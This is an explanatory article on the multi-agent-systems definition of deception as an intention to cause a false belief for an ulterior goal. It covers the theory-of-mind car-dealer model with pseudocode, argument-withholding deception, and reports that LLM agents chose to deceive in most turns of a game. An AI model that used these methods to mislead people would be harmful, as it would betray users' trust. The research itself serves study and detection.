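# Deception as the intention to cause a false belief for an ulterior goal

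## The definition and the ideas it uses

The computer scientist Ştefan Sarkadi and colleagues define deception as an agent's intention to make another agent believe something that the deceiver believes is false, in order to achieve an ulterior goal. The definition comes from research on multi-agent systems, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies programs that act on their own and interact with one another. Researchers in that field use the word "agent" for both these programs and people, so under this definition either can deceive or be deceived.

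Philosophers had argued for decades over how to define deception, nearly always with people in mind. Sarkadi and colleagues kept the emphasis that many philosophers put on intention, and wrote a definition they could use to build working programs.

### Why define deception for machines

In *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems*, Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues (2019) trace the idea of a deceptive machine to Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game, in which one player tries to make a judge identify the wrong person. They argue that such machines are worth studying because a theory of communication that leaves out deception is incomplete, and because autonomous programs may some day have reasons to deceive. In *Deception* (2018), Sarkadi writes that deception also seems a necessary step towards AI that emulates human thinking.

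Sarkadi has in mind a deceptive agent that can reason about how its words will change somebody's beliefs and has a motive for changing them. Most software that people now associate with deception does not qualify. For example, a program that makes deepfakes cannot work out what to show to whom, though its output may fool millions. In a chapter of *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (Castagna, Mosca and colleagues, 2020), Sarkadi calls such programs tools used by humans, who supply the intent. *Deception Analysis with Artificial Intelligence* (Sarkadi, 2024) also excludes chatbots that follow a script and "stochastic parrots", a critics' name for language models that produce sentences without understanding them.

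Language models have since become harder to classify. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, which Sarkadi co-authored, warn that an assistant built on a language model may present information selectively to steer its user. But they distinguish strategic deception from failures of reliability, such as errors a model states confidently. The working definition makes the same distinction, since a confident error is not deception unless an agent intended the listener to believe something false.

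### The wording and its four conditions

In Definition 1 of the 2019 paper, deception is the intention of a deceiver, Donald, to make a target, Ivan, accept as true something that Donald himself thinks false, where Donald does this for the sake of "an ulterior goal or desire". Sarkadi's 2020 chapter repeats the definition almost word for word, except that the deceiver intends to "make or cause" the target to believe the falsehood. Sarkadi doesn't explain the added verb there. "Cause" is perhaps wider, since a forger who leaves a letter where somebody will find it causes a belief without pressing it on anyone. Sarkadi applies the definition, including the ulterior goal, to a car-dealer program that Alison Panisson and colleagues presented at a workshop in 2018. The program deceives customers in order to sell a car.

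Other versions differ more. In a two-page paper from 2018, Sarkadi defines deception as an "intended action (or actions)" and mentions no ulterior goal in the definition itself. By 2024 deception is defined as an "intentional process", and the target may come to believe that a statement is true when the deceiver believes it is false, or that it is false when the deceiver believes it is true. The second case adds little, because believing that a statement is false is the same as believing that its negation is true. In *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception*, Song, Sarkadi and Han (2026) simulate populations of deceivers, truth-tellers and investigators. They describe deceivers more loosely, as agents that strategically pass on information, true or false, that will lead others to infer false beliefs. In their simulation, a numerical payoff replaces the ulterior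 goal.

The 2019 definition calls deception an intention rather than an action, but it is fairest to read it as meaning an intention on which the deceiver acts. Read strictly, it would imply that Donald deceives Ivan while still sitting at home with a plan, before he has done anything. That does not match the authors' usage. Their agents deceive by answering questions, and an agent that decides against a deceptive answer has, in their terms, not attempted deception.

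So read, it has four conditions:

- The deceiver acts on an intention.
- There is a proposition that the deceiver believes false.
- The deceiver intends the target to believe that proposition true.
- The deceiver has an ulterior goal, which the target's belief should help to bring about.

None of the four mentions a false statement. The deceiver may say only true things, and the proposition they intend the target to believe may be quite different from anything they say. Deception therefore differs from lying, which in these models means telling someone something one believes to be false.

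### Beliefs, desires, intentions and other minds

In Sarkadi's example, someone who hates tea and likes coffee wants a friend to think the opposite, so this person drinks tea in front of the friend every day. The friend rationally concludes that this person likes tea.

A BDI agent is a program that stores beliefs, desires and intentions as separate states and uses them to decide what to do. Beliefs are what the agent takes to be true, desires are what it would like to be true, and intentions are what it has decided to do. The tea drinker example shows why a programmer would store them separately. This person believes that tea is horrible, desires coffee, also desires that the friend be wrong about all this, and intends to drink tea. The intention conflicts with the desire for coffee, but an observer would see only that the person is drinking tea.

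Sarkadi concludes from the case that a researcher who studies only behaviour has the same evidence as the friend and will make the same mistake, because a deceiver can stage behaviour. Sarkadi therefore builds agents whose beliefs and goals a researcher can inspect. The argument is strong if the friend sees only the daily tea, but weaker if the friend can also look in the kitchen cupboard, since more evidence of behaviour would often expose the deceiver. Even then, the friend would be using behaviour to guess what the tea drinker intends, and the working definition is about that intention.

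The models write these states in symbols. Let a be the tea drinker, b the friend, and p the statement that a likes tea. Then:

- B_a(¬p) means that a believes p is false (the sign ¬ stands for "not").
- D_a(B_b(p)) means that a desires b to believe p.
- B_a(B_b(p)) means that a believes that b believes p, which will hold once the trick has worked and a has noticed.

The last formula is a nested belief, a belief about a belief. The nesting can go deeper. If b grows suspicious and a realises it, a has a belief about what b believes about a's own tastes. The 2019 paper has symbols for belief and desire but none for intention, and instead represents intention through the agent's procedure for choosing an answer.

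The position of the "not" matters. B_b(¬p) means that the friend believes the tea drinker dislikes tea, while ¬B_b(p) means only that the friend does not believe the tea drinker likes it. On the first morning the friend presumably believes neither p nor ¬p, which the paper calls being ignorant about p. The tea drinker may know this, but a waiter who has never met the friend has no idea what the friend believes. Sarkadi and colleagues give their programs separate rules for these two cases, because an agent can make use of knowing that its target has no opinion yet.

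An agent's theory of mind is its model of what another agent believes, wants and would infer. Psychologists have two accounts of how people form one. According to "theory-theory", a person holds a body of beliefs about other people's mental states. According to "simulation theory", a person imagines being in the other's place and reasons from there. The 2019 model uses theory-theory for what the deceiver already believes about the target's beliefs, and simulation to work out what the target would conclude on hearing something new. The tea drinker must believe that the friend takes daily tea-drinking as a sign of liking tea. If q is "a drinks tea every day", this belief is written B_a(B_b(q → p)), where the arrow means "if q, then p". A friend who assumed the tea was on doctor's orders would not draw that conclusion, and the plan would fail.

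Sarkadi and colleagues hold that a deceiver must have a theory of the target's mind. If Donald does something at random and Ivan forms a false belief as a result, they do not count it as deception, because Donald could not have reasoned towards that result without some model of Ivan. This requirement is not among the four conditions, but it follows fairly naturally from the intention, since it is hard to aim at a change in someone's mind with no idea of what is in it. To plant a belief simply by asserting it, though, a deceiver needs little more of a model than the assumption that people believe what they hear, which the 2019 paper calls the Trust Rule.

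Mirsky and colleagues note that theory of mind can support cooperation as well as deception, and that an assistant needs it to notice when its user has misunderstood something. They report that language models do well on many tests of theory of mind, but that the results shift with the phrasing of the task, and that a model may give a plausible account of someone's intentions without keeping it consistent over a conversation. BDI agents hold such an account explicitly, but writing it down takes a person a good deal of work.

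### Arguments and dialogue games

Some of the agents in this research deceive by arguing, and their programmers need a way to represent which arguments remain acceptable after a dispute. An argumentation framework, which Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995, is a set of arguments and a record of which ones attack which. Timotheus Kampik gives an example in the handbook that Castagna and colleagues edited, where r is "it is raining" and u is "I will leave the house without an umbrella". Since r attacks u and nothing attacks r, the sensible conclusion is to accept r and reject u. One writes this framework as ({r, u}, {(r, u)}), with the arguments first and the attacks second.

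A further argument s, "the rain has stopped", attacks r. Nothing attacks s, so s is accepted and r is rejected. This makes u acceptable again, although no one has argued for it. Dung calls a set of arguments admissible if no member attacks another member and the set attacks every argument that attacks one of its members. The set {s, u} is admissible because s attacks r, the only argument that attacks u. Formal work often uses the largest admissible sets, called "preferred extensions". If three arguments attack one another in a circle, only the empty set is admissible, though Kampik mentions that other tests would accept any one of the three. This matters for deception because someone who wants a housemate to get wet doesn't need to argue against umbrellas and can just say that the rain has stopped.

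A framework is static, whereas people put forward arguments one at a time, in conversation. McBurney and Parsons (2009), in *Dialogue Games for Agent Argumentation*, describe a dialogue game as a rule-governed interaction in which each player "moves" by making an utterance. The rules settle how the dialogue begins, what the players may say and when, who speaks next, and when the dialogue ends. Unlike the games of economic theory, a dialogue game has no payoffs and need not have a winner. Buying a second-hand car loosely resembles one. The buyer asks about the brakes and the seller answers, then the seller tries to persuade the buyer that the mileage is nothing to worry about, and then they haggle. McBurney and Parsons would call these phases information-seeking, persuasion and negotiation, and they note that the parties may not notice the shift from one to the next.

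A player who asserts something usually takes on a commitment, for instance to defend the assertion if the other player challenges it. A public record called the commitment store lists these commitments. McBurney and Parsons quote the philosopher Charles Hamblin, who describes the store as a kind of persona of beliefs that "need not correspond with his real beliefs". This gap makes the format useful for studying deception, because the seller's statements about the brakes and the seller's beliefs about them are stored separately, and anyone with access to the program can compare the two. McBurney and Parsons also insist that only the participants have goals, not the dialogue itself, and that participants may hide their goals. A seller can therefore enter what looks like a friendly exchange of information only to make the sale.

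### The philosophers' definition

James Edwin Mahon's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), starts from the dictionary definition, on which to deceive is to cause someone to believe something false. Mahon finds this too broad, because it would count a white object that looks red in a certain light as a deceiver, as well as a speaker whose innocent remark a listener misunderstands. The traditional definition therefore also requires that the deceiver cause the false belief intentionally and know or believe that it is false. Some philosophers reject the requirement that deception be intentional.

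Mahon then follows a series of objections that progressively lengthen the definition. The longest version, from Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan in 1977, also counts allowing a false belief and preventing a true one as deception, and drops the word "intentionally". Sarkadi quotes this version in 2024 and credits it to Mahon as well, though Mahon only reports it. Sarkadi complains that it lists ways of deceiving without defining the phenomenon. This complaint is partly justified against Chisholm and Feehan's version, but not against the traditional definition, which is as short as Sarkadi's own.

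The two compact definitions differ in two ways, one of which concerns success. In Mahon's account, "deceive" is a success verb, so an act that produces no false belief is not an act of deceiving. If the friend sees through the tea-drinking, the tea drinker has tried to deceive and failed. Under the working definition, the failed attempt is already deception. Sarkadi and colleagues define successful deception separately, as the case where the target finally reaches a belief that the deceiver wanted it to reach and believes to be false. This helps people who build deceivers and want to study how they fail. But Sarkadi and colleagues use a different standard in the 2020 chapter, where deception succeeds when the deceiver achieves the ulterior goal. Suppose the seller convinces the buyer that a bad car is worth buying, and the bank then refuses the buyer a loan. The deception has succeeded by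 the 2019 standard but not by the 2020 standard, if the goal was a sale.

The other difference is the ulterior goal, which the traditional definition does not require. According to Mahon's entry, a person who deliberately sends a stranger down the wrong road for no further reason deceives the stranger. The working definition also counts this as deception if the ulterior goal can be as slight as the desire that the target believe the falsehood, which Sarkadi allows in the 2020 chapter. Otherwise, it seems to exclude this case.

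## How an agent built on the definition decides to deceive

The working definition doesn't specify how a program gets from an intention to deceive to a particular sentence. Sarkadi and colleagues modelled this in 2019 for a single exchange, in which Ivan asks a question, Donald chooses an answer, and Ivan draws a conclusion from it. They based much of the model on two theories of human deception. Information Manipulation Theory 2, by the communication researcher Steven McCornack and colleagues, explains how people deceive by manipulating information. Interpersonal Deception Theory, by David Buller and Judee Burgoon, deals with the social constraints on a deceiver, such as how far the other person trusts them. According to Sarkadi, neither theory mentions theory of mind explicitly, though both seem to assume it. Theory of mind is central to the 2019 model.

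In one example, Donald is a car dealer and Ivan is a possible buyer. Let q be "the BMW is safe" and p be "Ivan should buy the BMW". Donald believes both are false and wants Ivan to believe p.

### Three preconditions

Sarkadi and colleagues call an exchange deceptive, whether the attempt succeeds or fails, only if three preconditions hold.

The precondition the authors name "Known Unknown" is that Ivan knows he lacks some piece of knowledge, in this case whether the BMW is safe. They admit that deception doesn't strictly need this precondition, since Donald could volunteer a fact that Ivan had never thought to ask about. They include it mainly to give Ivan a reason to ask.

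The "Unknown Unknown" precondition requires that Ivan is not yet aware of the conclusion Donald wants him to reach. The 2019 paper describes this precondition as strong. If Ivan already believed the conclusion, Donald could not cause him to believe it. If Ivan already believed the opposite, he would need a way to decide between conflicting beliefs, which the program lacks. This makes the model narrower than the definition. A dealer who talks a buyer out of a correct belief that a car is unsafe, in order to sell it, meets all four conditions of the definition, but the model can't represent him. *AVCORP* (Saad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of annotated deception games, uses a very similar definition in which the deceiver may lead the target to "form or keep" a false belief, while the 2019 model covers only forming one.

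The last precondition, "Theory of the Target's Mind", is that Donald has a model of Ivan. The authors argue that Donald cannot know what Ivan might infer from an answer unless he knows what Ivan knows and can reason about it as Ivan would. The argument works well for the BMW, because a dealer who did not know that Ivan treats safety as a reason to buy would have no more reason to say "it is safe" than "it is blue". But "know" is too strong, since even in the authors' own model Donald has only a degree of confidence in his picture of Ivan.

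Others also link deception to modelling a mind. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) cites work from 1983 in which the psychologist Heinz Wimmer and a colleague took deceptive action as a sign of theory of mind, because a deceiver's plan has another person's false belief as a sub-goal. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) lists theory of mind among the capabilities an AI system needs to deceive, and cites the 2019 model in support.

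### The three procedures

Two of the model's procedures have Latin names from Information Manipulation Theory 2. In Pars Pro Toto ("the part for the whole"), a speaker selects just enough information to convey a whole meaning. In Totum Ex Parte ("the whole from the part"), the listener reconstructs that meaning from the words and the context. People do both in honest conversation too, but Donald selects the information so that Ivan will reconstruct a false meaning.

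To choose an answer, Donald first needs to predict its effect. This is the job of Simulate ToM, where "ToM" stands for theory of mind:

```
SIMULATE ToM (answer, p, Donald's model of Ivan)
  add the answer to Ivan's beliefs in the model
  if p now follows from those beliefs, return TRUE
  otherwise, return FALSE
```

The opening step relies on the Trust Rule, the assumption that Ivan believes what he hears. Donald then runs the simulation once for each thing he could say:

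```
PARS PRO TOTO (possible answers, p, model of Ivan, threshold)
  chosen answer = none
  for each possible answer:
      if SIMULATE ToM returns TRUE for it:
          estimate the chance of success, θ
          if θ is at least the threshold:
              chosen answer = this answer
  if chosen answer is still none:
      pick at random an answer for which
      SIMULATE ToM returns FALSE
  say the chosen answer
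```

The authors call this backward induction, because Donald starts from the belief he wants Ivan to have and looks for an answer that leads to it. Ivan's procedure is simpler and includes no simulation of Donald:

```
TOTUM EX PARTE (q, Ivan's beliefs, trust α, threshold)
  if Ivan is ignorant about q and believes Donald is not:
      ask Donald whether q
  receive the answer
  if α is at least the threshold:
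      add the answer to Ivan's beliefs
  otherwise:
      add the opposite of the answer
  if Ivan now believes q, and p follows from his
  beliefs with q but not without q:
      conclude p
  otherwise, conclude nothing
```

The words "but not without q" ensure that Ivan's conclusion that he should buy the car depends on his new belief about its safety. If his other beliefs already implied that conclusion, the procedure would not count it as a result of the exchange.

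Pars Pro Toto has no step that checks whether Donald believes p is false. A dealer who sincerely thought the BMW was safe and worth buying would run the same simulations and give the same answer. Donald is a deceiver only because of the beliefs the programmer gave him at the start. This fits the definition, whose conditions concern what the deceiver believes and intends, but it also means the procedure is for persuasion in general.

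### Estimating the chance of success

Donald does not go ahead merely because an answer would work on a trusting Ivan. He also estimates how likely he is to succeed, using three numbers between 0 and 1:

- α is Ivan's trust in the information that Donald provides.
- β is Donald's communicative skill, which in this model means skill at reading how much Ivan trusts him.
- γ is Donald's confidence in his model of Ivan's mind.

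The estimate is θ = α × β × γ. Trust (α) and skill (β) come from Interpersonal Deception Theory, and the 2019 model adds γ to represent a deceiver who acts under uncertainty. β is narrower than skill in the original theory because the model leaves out cognitive load, the mental effort of deceiving. As Sarkadi explains the theory, a skilled communicator copes better with this load and so gives off fewer cues that contradict the message.

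Whether Donald attempts deception depends on θ and his profile. A reckless deceiver tries if θ is at least 0.25, and a cautious one only if it is at least 0.75. Ivan also has a profile, which he applies to α. A credulous target believes an answer if α is at least 0.25, while a sceptical one requires at least 0.75. Because θ is the product of α, β and γ, if all three are equal, each must reach about 0.91 before a cautious deceiver will try, but only about 0.63 for a reckless one.

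The estimate θ does not depend on which answer Donald is considering, so all answers that would lead Ivan to believe p get the same θ. Donald can use θ to decide whether to deceive, but not to choose the best deceptive answer.

### The dealer and the BMW

In the authors' worked case, Donald is reckless, Ivan is sceptical, and α, β and γ are all 0.8. Both believe that if a car is safe, then Ivan should buy it, and Donald knows that Ivan believes this. The exchange then runs as follows:

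1. Ivan does not know whether the BMW is safe and believes that Donald does, so he asks.
2. Donald simulates answering "it is not safe". The imagined Ivan believes this, and his rule about safe cars gives him no reason to buy. The answer fails.
3. Donald simulates answering "it is safe". The imagined Ivan believes this, applies his rule and concludes that he should buy the BMW, which is what Donald wants.
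4. Donald computes θ = 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512. This is above his threshold of 0.25, so he says that the BMW is safe.
5. Ivan's trust of 0.8 is above his own threshold of 0.75. He believes Donald and concludes that he should buy.

Donald has lied about q to make Ivan falsely believe p. If Donald had believed q, the same answer would have deceived Ivan without being a lie. Donald's belief that p is false has to be a separate assumption, because it doesn't follow from the others. "If a car is safe, Ivan should buy it" and "the BMW is not safe" don't determine whether Ivan should buy the BMW, since an unsafe car could still be a bargain for someone who wants the parts.

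Small changes in the numbers or profiles change the outcome. A cautious Donald with the same estimate of 0.512 would not risk lying and would tell Ivan that the BMW is unsafe. If Donald is reckless but Ivan's trust is lowered to 0.5, the estimate falls to 0.32. Donald still lies, but a sceptical Ivan no longer believes him and decides that the car is unsafe. A credulous Ivan would still believe him.

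Sarkadi and colleagues tabulate the outcomes for all four pairings of profiles, and mark some combinations of α and θ as impossible because β and γ are at most 1, so θ can never be higher than α. An attempt at deception can therefore fail only when a reckless deceiver meets a sceptical target whose trust is at least 0.25 but below 0.75. A cautious deceiver never fails, because he tries only when Ivan's trust is at least 0.75, which is enough even for a sceptic.

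### The rules in Jason

The authors implemented the model in Jason, a programming language for BDI agents. One reason for choosing it was that Jason labels each belief with its source, so that if a seller has told an agent that a car is safe, the agent stores

```
safe(car1)[source(seller)]
```

An agent's theory of mind is a further set of stored beliefs, to which the programmer adds rules such as this one, where ":-" means "if":

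```
believes(Ag, C) :- believes(Ag, inference(C, P)) & believes(Ag, P)
```

Another agent believes C if it believes P and can infer C from P. With this rule, Donald can work out that Ivan will want to buy a car he thinks is safe. With a companion rule that works backward from C to P, Donald can identify which belief Ivan still lacks.

Four more rules govern the conversation. In them, the function Conf() stands for Donald's decision about whether deception is likely enough to succeed, and the function Trust() stands for Ivan's decision about whether to trust the answer.

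| Rule | When it applies | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| ASK1 | Ivan asks whether q. Donald believes that Ivan is ignorant about q and would infer p from it. Conf() is true. | Donald answers q, whatever he believes about it. |
| ASK2 | The situation is the same, but Conf() is false. | Donald answers truthfully, or replies that he doesn't know. |
| RESPONSE1 | Ivan receives an answer, and Trust() is true. | Ivan adds the answer to his beliefs. |
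| RESPONSE2 | Ivan receives an answer, and Trust() is false. | Ivan adds the opposite of the answer to his beliefs. |

In the BMW case, Donald's program applies ASK1 and Ivan's applies RESPONSE1. Ivan stores "the BMW is safe" with Donald as its source. Another rule lets an agent infer that the source of a statement believes it, so Ivan can also form the false belief that Donald thinks the car is safe.

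ASK2 differs slightly from Pars Pro Toto. When Donald gives up on deceiving, ASK2 makes him tell the truth, while Pars Pro Toto makes him pick a random answer that would not lead Ivan to p. The two give the same result for the BMW, since "it is not safe" is the only such answer and Donald believes it. They differ if Donald thinks the BMW is safe but a bad buy for some other reason, such as its price. Under Pars Pro Toto, he would then say that the car is unsafe, which is a pointless lie. Under ASK2, he would say that it is safe, and a trusting Ivan would still draw the false conclusion. ASK2, the Jason version, is closer to the authors' stated aim of a deceiver who falls back on honesty.

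### Weaknesses of the model

Everything in the BMW case depends on the three values of 0.8, which the authors chose. They say they offer no way of computing α, β or γ because that would change the focus of the paper. This is reasonable for a demonstration that deception can be modelled, but the model can't predict whether a particular dealer would lie to a particular buyer. It also fixes trust before the conversation starts, whereas real deceivers try to build it as they talk. Masters, Sarkadi and colleagues (2026), in *Inside Deception*, report on a workshop at which researchers from fields including cybersecurity and marketing examined 21 factors that contribute to deceiving people. The report concentrates on repeating a falsehood through several channels and on "emotional accelerators" such as trust, ego, urgency and social proof. The model gives Donald no way to use such accelerators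 on Ivan, for example by flattering him or telling him that another buyer is coming at noon.

The formula for θ is harder to defend. Sarkadi and colleagues describe θ as a conditional probability, the probability of one thing given another, but they compute it by multiplying. Multiplying gives the probability that several things are all true, and only if they are independent. They probably aren't, since a dealer who reads people well is also likely to have a good model of the buyer. If three things each have a probability of 0.8, the probability that all three hold can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8, depending on how they are related. A reckless dealer would go ahead anywhere in that range, but a cautious dealer's decision might depend on the exact value. The formula also makes a dealer who reads people poorly underestimate his chances, because a low β can only reduce θ. The model therefore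 cannot represent an overconfident liar, who thinks the buyer trusts him when the buyer doesn't.

The model of Ivan's distrust is just as crude. If he distrusts Donald, he believes the opposite of whatever Donald says. When Donald tells him the truth, Ivan therefore ends up with a false belief, even though Donald did not try to deceive him. A real buyer who distrusts a dealer would more likely ignore the answer and ask a mechanic.

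A cleverer Donald could exploit Ivan's distrust by "double bluffing", which *Sophisticated Deception in Junior Middle School Students* describes as telling the truth to somebody who is expected not to believe it. Donald can't plan a double bluff because Simulate ToM always assumes that Ivan believes the answer, and Ivan's distrust enters only later, as a lower θ. Donald's designers acknowledge that he would need a higher order of theory of mind to plan one.

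Their evaluation consists of worked runs and the tables of outcomes. They gathered no data from people, and present this partly as an advantage because it lets them study deceptive machines without user studies. They contrast their approach with a "lying machine" that M. H. Clark designed in 2010 to exploit common fallacies in reasoning, and which was tested with users. The tables show what follows from their assumptions, but not whether people trust, doubt or lie in anything like this way. Sarkadi later complained that implementations of such models usually lack automated explanations that a user could follow.

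### Later work on theory of mind and deception

Sarkadi and colleagues proposed extensions that included deeper theory of mind and a target who simulates the deceiver. Donald's beliefs about Ivan's beliefs are first-order theory of mind. With second-order theory of mind, Donald would also have beliefs about what Ivan believes about him. Dias, Aylett and Paiva (2013) had already built a deception game for intercultural training of children, and their results were consistent with two levels supporting deceptive behaviour better than one. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (2022) explains why the extra level matters when players have secret roles. Suppose a red player can see the general, and acting on this knowledge would look like a red move. Whether the move reveals the player's role depends on whether the blue player knows the red player can see the general. The deceivers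 in that work stop at second-order reasoning, because earlier research found limited benefit in going deeper.

When deceivers compete with opponents, an agent's success depends on how deep its theory of mind is relative to theirs. Sarkadi studied this in *An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind* (2023), using an "Evolutionary Deception Game" played in societies where some agents deceive, others investigate deception, and their levels of theory of mind differ. Investigators needed to be one level above the deceivers to dominate them, which produced a cycle of escalation. By that standard the 2019 Ivan is badly outmatched, since his only belief about Donald's mind is that Donald knows whether the car is safe.

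A programmer gave Donald the desire that Ivan believe p, but the agents in *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (2023), by Nitay Alon and colleagues, have no such built-in desire. They only maximise their own reward, plan ahead and model each other. One simulated buyer nevertheless learned to feign interest in the item it wanted less, to mislead the seller about its preferences. A seller with enough theory of mind responded by partly ignoring the buyer's behaviour. The false belief was a means to a better deal for the buyer, as it is for the car dealer.

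More theory of mind does not always help the target. In *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (2024), overly cautious agents came to believe that an honest partner was trying to trick them, and did worse as a result. Alon contrasts this pattern with Sarkadi's arms race in *Theory of Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games* (2026). The two findings may well be compatible, since Sarkadi's game pits investigators against deceivers, so suspicion is often correct, while Alon's cautious agents do badly when they meet somebody honest. The 2019 Ivan can make the same mistake, but only because of a fixed threshold, whereas Alon's agents arrive at it through reasoning.

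A target may be able to protect itself without understanding the deceiver. In *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), an agent with a limited depth of theory of mind cannot correctly model one that reasons more deeply, but it can notice when the other agent doesn't behave as expected. It then stops relying on its model of the opponent and switches to a defensive policy. In a repeated bargaining game where one player offers a split of some money and the other accepts or rejects it, the threat of this switch deterred more sophisticated players from manipulation and led to more equal outcomes. In the BMW example, Ivan could protect himself by walking away when Donald behaves unexpectedly, even if he couldn't work out what Donald wants.

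Other models describe what happens to whole populations of deceivers but leave out the detailed minds. In *The evolution of deception* (2021), Sarkadi and another group of colleagues treat deception as behaviour that looks cooperative to the target but isn't. They study it in public goods games, in which players gain from a common pool whether or not they contribute. Song and colleagues placed 900 agents on networks, where they tended to copy others who earned more. They then fixed some agents as permanent truth-tellers or permanent investigators. On a grid where every agent had four neighbours, permanent truth-tellers increased deception. When they were 13 per cent of the population, deceivers made up about 85 per cent of the remaining agents, because truth-tellers never check what they hear and are easy to exploit. Permanent investigators had the opposite effect, and at 29 per cent of the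 population they raised truth-tellers to about 66 per cent of the rest. The investigators never made errors, however, so this result probably overstates their effect. None of these agents has beliefs, so the model can show when deception benefits the deceiver but not whether anyone intended it.

Language models can put their reasoning about other minds into words. The poker-playing agents in *Readable Minds* (2026) write down their models of their opponents in ordinary language. *Evolving Deception* (2026) uses agents' written reflections to separate deliberate deception from error. Without evolutionary pressure specifically towards deception, agents running on the language model Gemini explicitly chose to deceive in 80 per cent of turns, and those running on Qwen in 60 per cent. These reflections are better evidence of intention than a false statement alone, but they might not be what produces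 an agent's bids. The evidence is stronger for Donald, because his program uses his stored beliefs and desires to choose an answer.

Saad and colleagues trained a detector rather than building a deceiver. They use the same two communication theories as the 2019 model, which they note came without a training dataset. Their own dataset has 5,000 statements from 250 simulated games of Avalon, in which two "Evil" players hide among three "Good" ones. Language models generated nearly all the dialogue, usually following an assigned tactic such as cherry-picking or hard lying. One Good player, the Investigator, records how suspicious each of the others seems and what each believes. For strong suspects, the Investigator also records second-order beliefs, about what the suspect wants others to believe.

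The team trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, on these records. Its best version named exactly the two Evil players in 18 of 25 new simulated games, matching the much larger Claude Opus 5.5. In 20 games between humans, training improved the model's round-by-round judgements but did not reliably improve its final verdicts. The trained versions named exactly the right players in 20 to 47 per cent of these games, compared with 20 or 40 per cent for the untrained model, depending on the prompt.

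## How agents deceive through arguments, including true ones

In the 2019 model, Ivan has no way to decide between conflicting beliefs, so Donald cannot persuade him to drop one. A target who reasons with an argumentation framework can change their mind, and a deceiver can exploit this without saying anything false, by choosing which arguments to disclose.

### The bank example

The computer scientist Martin Caminada, in *Truth, Lies and Bullshit* (2009), imagines a bank called Hortis and three arguments about it:

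- A: Hortis is close to bankruptcy, because it put so much money into mortgage-backed securities.
- B: The state will save Hortis, because the finance minister promised it.
- C: The state cannot afford to save Hortis.

Argument B attacks argument A, and argument C attacks B. Under Caminada's rules, a person may accept an argument only if they reject everything that attacks it, and may reject it only if they accept at least one argument that attacks it. If neither condition holds, they abstain. So a person must accept any argument that nothing attacks.

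Suppose argument B attacks argument A, and argument C attacks B. Someone who knows only A accepts it, since they know of no objection. Someone who knows A and B must accept B, because they know of no argument against it, and must therefore reject A. Someone who knows all three accepts C and so rejects B, which was the only objection to A, so they accept A.

In the example, Alex has only A and Bob has all three. They agree that the bank is near collapse, but Bob has some reason for wanting Alex to think otherwise. Bob can choose between four disclosures:

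| What Bob tells Alex | Arguments Alex then has | Alex's verdict on A |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A | Accepts |
| C | A, C | Accepts |
| B | A, B | Rejects |
| B and C | A, B, C | Accepts |

To deceive Alex, Bob must disclose B without C, and he must be fairly sure that Alex doesn't already know C. If Alex has been reading about the state's finances, he will reject B as soon as he hears it and go on believing A. Bob therefore needs a model of what Alex knows, as Donald needs a model of Ivan.

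If Bob states B as "the state will save Hortis", he is lying to Alex, because he believes this is false. Caminada instead has him say only that the minister was on television yesterday, promising that the state would step in. That statement is true, and Alex draws the false conclusion himself. The framework treats B as a single unit, so it represents both versions the same way.

A third person, Charles, has A and B but has never heard of C, and he sincerely thinks the state will save the bank. If Charles told Alex about the minister's promise, Alex would hear the same words and change his mind in the same way. This would not be deception under the working definition, because Charles believes the conclusion. To tell Bob from Charles, an observer has to know that Bob has C.

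Caminada also proposes a measure of knowledge, on which one person knows at least as much as another about an argument if the first has every argument the second has. By this measure, Charles knows more about A than Alex does, even though Alex's verdict is the one the full set of arguments supports. Caminada admits that this is controversial. The measure also implies that Bob makes Alex more knowledgeable by deceiving him. There is some truth in this, even if it sounds wrong, since Alex has learned a real fact about the bank, and that fact misled him.

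### Why a missing argument can produce a false belief

Classical logic is monotonic, which means that a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more are added. If someone reasons only with classical logic and all their beliefs are true, withholding a fact can leave them ignorant but cannot give them a false belief.

Everyday reasoning is mostly non-monotonic, meaning that new information can overturn a conclusion. In the standard example, most people who hear that Tweety is a bird conclude that Tweety can fly, but take this back when they hear that Tweety is a penguin. A speaker who knows both facts and mentions only the first has said nothing false, but the listener now wrongly believes that Tweety can fly.

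Caminada also gives a more ordinary case. Someone who wants a friend to visit for the weekend truthfully mentions that the newspaper predicts good weather. But the speaker knows that the newspaper's forecasts are notoriously unreliable and that the television news, which is much more reliable, predicts rain. The friend concludes that the weather will probably be good. The speaker has withheld two facts, either of which could have prevented that conclusion. The television forecast is evidence for the opposite conclusion, while the newspaper's record is a reason not to infer anything from its forecast.

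Caminada writes that the Tweety deception would be impossible in classical logic. This is slightly too strong, because a true statement can also mislead a classical reasoner who already believes a false rule. A listener who believes that every bird flies, without exception, will deduce that Tweety flies when told that Tweety is a bird, and will see no reason to retract that conclusion on hearing about penguins.

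Sarkadi and colleagues note that Donald could also deceive Ivan by truthfully calling the BMW safe, but that requires a false rule of this kind. In their setup, Donald shares Ivan's rule about safe cars, so he would contradict himself if he believed both that the car was safe and that Ivan should not buy it. To deceive Ivan with the true claim, Donald has to reject the rule while knowing that Ivan accepts it.

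### Dishonest claims in a debate

Chiaki Sakama, a Japanese computer scientist, studied what happens when both sides argue. In the debate games that Sakama (2012), in *Dishonest Arguments in Debate Games*, introduced, two players take turns to make claims, each defeating the other's last argument, and a player may use false or inaccurate arguments to win. Sakama (2013), in *Debate Games in Logic Programming*, works through a trial:

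1. The prosecutor argues that the suspect is guilty, because he had a motive.
2. The defence replies that there is no evidence.
3. The prosecutor produces an eyewitness.
4. The defence objects that it was dark, so the testimony isn't credible.
5. The prosecutor answers that it was not dark, because the witness saw the suspect by the light of the victim's apartment.

The last answer relies on the rule "if there was a light, it was not dark, unless the light was broken". The prosecutor knows that the light was broken but keeps quiet about the exception. Without this answer, the prosecutor would have lost.

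Sakama grades claims by how they relate to the speaker's beliefs:

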